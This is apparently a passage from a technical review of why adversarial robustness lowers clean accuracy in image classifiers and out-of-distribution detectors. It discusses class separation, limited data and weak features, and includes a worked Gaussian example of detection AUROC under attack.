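Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar exceptions.

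Twice the radius is the critical distance because, when classes are farther apart than that, a simple classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. If the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a picture of a dog that an attacker has moved by $\epsilon$ is still within $\epsilon$ of the dog class and more than $\epsilon$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Natural error and boundary error, the two parts into which Zhang and colleagues divide robust error, are then both zero. Their example of alternating intervals has a trade-off because its classes touch, and the example from Tsipras and colleagues has one because its normal distributions overlap.

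However, building this classifier requires knowing every image that could occur in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances only between actual images, so their results do not show that perfect performance is possible on the whole distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets, because close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to appear there.

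Large distances between sampled images don't rule out an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues show. In a sample of 60,000 points with 10,000 weak features each, any two points will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attack radius of 0.06. The sample easily passes the separation test, and a classifier that memorised it could be robust on those points. But no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new points from the same distribution.

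Yang and colleagues also looked at where real networks lose accuracy. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly without an attack and about 93% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell much less between training and test images, from 100% to 93.8%. The robust network therefore fitted its training images almost perfectly but did not generalise well.

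Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. For TRADES with $\beta=3$ on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by only 0.9 points, leaving it 7.4 points below that of the ordinary network.

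Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The dropout results show that part of it does, at least on SVHN. But Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the objection that some classifiers, such as people, are both accurate and robust. They point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using features that people ignore. Robust training would stop the network from using those features, so its accuracy would fall even if a better robust classifier existed.

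### The effect of limited training data

A third explanation is that a good robust classifier exists but takes more data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes with normally distributed features. In their setting, one training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. But to learn a robust classifier for a fixed attack radius, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

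The reason is that errors in the learned weights cancel out on clean data but add up under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 features with means of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each has a standard deviation of 4. A classifier that uses a single training example as its weights classifies practically every clean point correctly, because the errors in the weights are random and largely cancel. But the errors also make the weights much larger on average, and an attacker can exploit every weight. Changing each feature by 0.3 reduces accuracy to little better than chance. If the classifier averages 16 examples instead, most of the error disappears, and the same attack has almost no effect on accuracy.

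The requirement also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any attack smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost black and white, and robust training on them needed far fewer images when the network included a similar rounding step. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may be one reason adversarial training lowered RODEO's clean AUROC on CIFAR and medical images but not on MNIST.

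These results explain why robust accuracy needs more data, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this drop can occur even when every altered example has the correct label and a perfect robust solution exists.

They illustrate this with linear regression on three features. Suppose the true value is $x_1+x_3$. From the training point (0, 0, 1) with value 1, the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are (0, 0, 1). Adding the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1, changes these weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight improves, but the second moves from its correct value of 0 to 0.5. If the features are independent with zero means, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on new data rises from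 1 to 2.75. With enough additional points in different directions, the learner would recover the true weights and the error would disappear.

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed reducing this error with robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of extra images, and the robust network then trains on these and the original images. They proved that, for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary solution, and that an attack does not increase its error.

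In real networks, extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training without extra images lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.9 points. With the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues collected, clean accuracy was 96.4% after ordinary self-training and 91.8% after robust self-training, a gap of 4.6 points. Accuracy under attack also rose, from 45.8% without the extra images to 58.5% with them.

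The type of attack also affects whether robustness lowers clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist small rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. The effect depends on whether the changes the network learns to ignore would otherwise have helped it classify images.

Experiments have given different results on how the amount of training data affects the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when data were plentiful. Both results fit an analysis by Min and colleagues. As Raghunathan and colleagues summarise it, the loss under weak attacks first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing,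 but under attacks strong enough to change the true answer it never disappears.

### Theory about detection

These four arguments all concern classification. Theoretical work on detection has mostly addressed other questions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies when detection is learnable and leaves robustness to future research. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method can learn to detect outliers uniformly well if the possible ID and OOD distributions are varied enough, but its setting includes no attacker. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves a "sensitive-robust dilemma", but it uses "robust" to mean that a classifier still works on shifted versions of its ID data, not that it resists attacks.

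Chen and colleagues include an attacker in the theory behind ATOM. They assume that ID data follow a normal distribution with $d$ features and that nearly all outliers lie outside a ball around its centre. The ball is large enough to leave a margin, measured by $\gamma$, even after an attacker has moved the outliers inwards. They prove that a good robust detector exists under these conditions. Learning one from ID data alone takes on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, that is on the order of 3,000 examples at $\gamma=1$ and 30 at $\gamma=10$.

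This result resembles those for classification in that a robust solution exists if the distributions are far enough apart, and learning it takes more data if they are closer together. It does not show whether the most robust detector must have a lower clean AUROC when ID images and outliers overlap.

### An example with overlapping ID and OOD features

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It applies the argument of Tsipras and colleagues to detection.

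Suppose each image has 101 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ID mean exceeds the OOD mean by 2 in one strong feature and by 0.2 in each of 100 weak features. An attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The detector computes a weighted sum of the features $x_i$, with weights $w_i\ge 0$, and treats higher sums as more ID-like.

The difference between the scores of a random ID image and a random outlier is then normally distributed. Its mean is the weighted sum of the mean differences $\Delta_i$. Its variance is $2\sum_i w_i^2$, because the two scores vary independently. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

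$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right),\qquad m_i=\Delta_i-0.1\,k$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and $k$ is the number of attacked sides. It is 0 for clean images, 1 for an outlier-only attack and 2 for a two-sided attack. The fraction after $1/\sqrt{2}$ is the separation between the two groups of scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the separation is largest when each weight is proportional to $m_i$, or zero if $m_i$ is negative. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the same rule for linear classifiers.

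On clean images, the best weights are 2 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one. The separation is $\sqrt{2^2+100\times0.2^2}=2.83$, which gives an AUROC of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. Together, the 100 weak features contribute as much to this result as the strong one.

Under a two-sided attack, each mean difference shrinks by 0.2, which leaves 1.8 for the strong feature and 0 for each weak one. The best detector against this attack therefore ignores the weak features. On clean images, its separation is 2 and its AUROC is $\Phi(1.41)$, or 92.1%. Under an outlier-only attack, each difference shrinks by only 0.1, so the best detector gives the strong feature a weight of 1.9 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1. Its clean AUROC is 97.2%. The table compares the three detectors.

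| Detector | Weights, strong / weak | Clean AUROC (%) | AUROC, outliers attacked (%) | AUROC, both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean images | 2.0 / 0.2 | 97.7 | 92.6 | 81.6 |
| Best under an outlier-only attack | 1.9 / 0.1 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 87.0 |
| Best under a two-sided attack | 1.8 / 0.0 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 89.8 |

Robustness to the two-sided attack therefore lowers clean AUROC by 5.6 points, and robustness to the outlier-only attack lowers it by 0.5. More training data would not reduce these losses, because the weights already assume exact knowledge of the means. A more complex detector would not help either. For classification, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that no classifier resists attacks on two such normal distributions better than a linear one. The same reasoning applies to AUROC, because an attacker can shift all the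 features to leave two normal distributions with smaller mean differences, and a linear score separates these best.

In this example, most of the gain in robustness comes with little loss in clean detection. The middle detector's clean AUROC is only 0.5 points lower than the first's, while its two-sided AUROC is 5.4 points higher. The third detector gains another 2.8 points of two-sided AUROC but loses another 5.1 points of clean AUROC. A user who expects few attacks would do better with the middle detector, much as a HALO user might choose a lower $\beta$.

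If features had only two strengths, increasing the two-sided attack radius between 0.1 and 1 would cause no further clean loss. Real images probably contain features of many strengths, so each increase in radius would make a few more of them useless. That would fit the steady decline in clean AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues measured in adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

The resizing traces that may inflate some baselines' results would be weak features of this kind, because a single pixel contains almost no evidence of resizing. ProoD's classifier is trained without adversarial attacks, so it can keep such features, but an attacker can still reverse them.

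### An example with separated regions

In the two-dimensional experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, by contrast, the ID and outlier regions stayed apart even under attack. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with attacks on both ID and outlier points, learned perfect classification and detection boundaries. The version trained without attacks was also perfect on clean points, so robustness did not reduce clean accuracy or clean detection.

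This experiment avoids both causes of a trade-off. The regions have sharp edges and lie far apart, so no feature is useful on clean points but unreliable under attack. With only two features, the 1,000 training points cover the regions densely, so the network hardly has to generalise. In contrast, CIFAR's 50,000 training images, with 3,072 pixel values each, cover only a tiny part of the possible range.

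The proof by Yang and colleagues works for any two separated sets, so it also applies to detection, where the sets are ID images and outliers. A detector can score each image by its distance to the nearest possible ID image. If every outlier is more than $2\epsilon$ from every ID image, attacked ID images score at most $\epsilon$ and attacked outliers score more than $\epsilon$, so their scores never overlap. If the attacker can alter only outliers, a gap of more than $\epsilon$ is enough, because ID images keep a score of zero. Perfect classification also requires a gap of more than $2\epsilon$ between the ID classes if an attacker can alter ID images.

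In the separated case, every image that could occur satisfies this condition, so any clean loss comes from limited data or imperfect training. In the overlapping case, the two distributions share part of their range, and weak features help to tell them apart. The same ID set can fall under either case, depending on the OOD set. CIFAR-10 photographs differ from house numbers in large features that no small change can erase, but the difference between a CIFAR-10 truck and a pickup truck may depend more on fine detail.

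### Outliers within reach of an ID image

If an ID image and an outlier differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within 8/255 of both. A two-sided attack can therefore turn both into that same image, and no detector can then tell them apart. If they differ by at most 8/255, an attacker can make them identical by altering only the outlier.

An ordinary detector may rank such a pair correctly on clean images by using a small detail, but the attack can reverse that ranking. The best possible result under attack is a tie, which counts as half. To guarantee a tie, the detector has to give both images the same score, so they also tie on clean images. If every pair were this close, guaranteeing ties would lower clean AUROC from as much as 100% to 50% and raise attacked AUROC from as little as zero to 50%. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal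 Couplings* (2019) proves a similar result for two normal distributions with equal variances. Once the attack radius reaches half the distance between their means, no classifier does better under attack than one that always gives the same answer.

A few such pairs would hardly affect AUROC, because it averages over all pairs. They would matter if many outliers lay close to typical ID images. Yang and colleagues measured distances within datasets, not between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the smallest distance they found between CIFAR-10 classes was 0.212, or about 54/255, so different photographs from the two datasets are probably also more than 16/255 apart. Outliers this close to ID images seem more likely in medical imaging or industrial inspection, where a faint mark can be the only difference between an outlier and a normal image.

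The losses on CIFAR-100 outliers therefore probably don't come from pairs that an attacker can make identical. They could come from weak features, limited data or both. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the gap between clean and attacked detection to the wide variety of possible outliers and to adversarial training's need for more data, but they don't test how much of the gap would remain with more data.

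Researchers could separate the two causes by training HALO and outlier exposure on increasingly large sets of images. The loss in clean performance should eventually shrink towards zero if limited data causes it, but level off above zero if weak features do. The existing test of HALO with extra images cannot distinguish these causes because it lacked a matching baseline.
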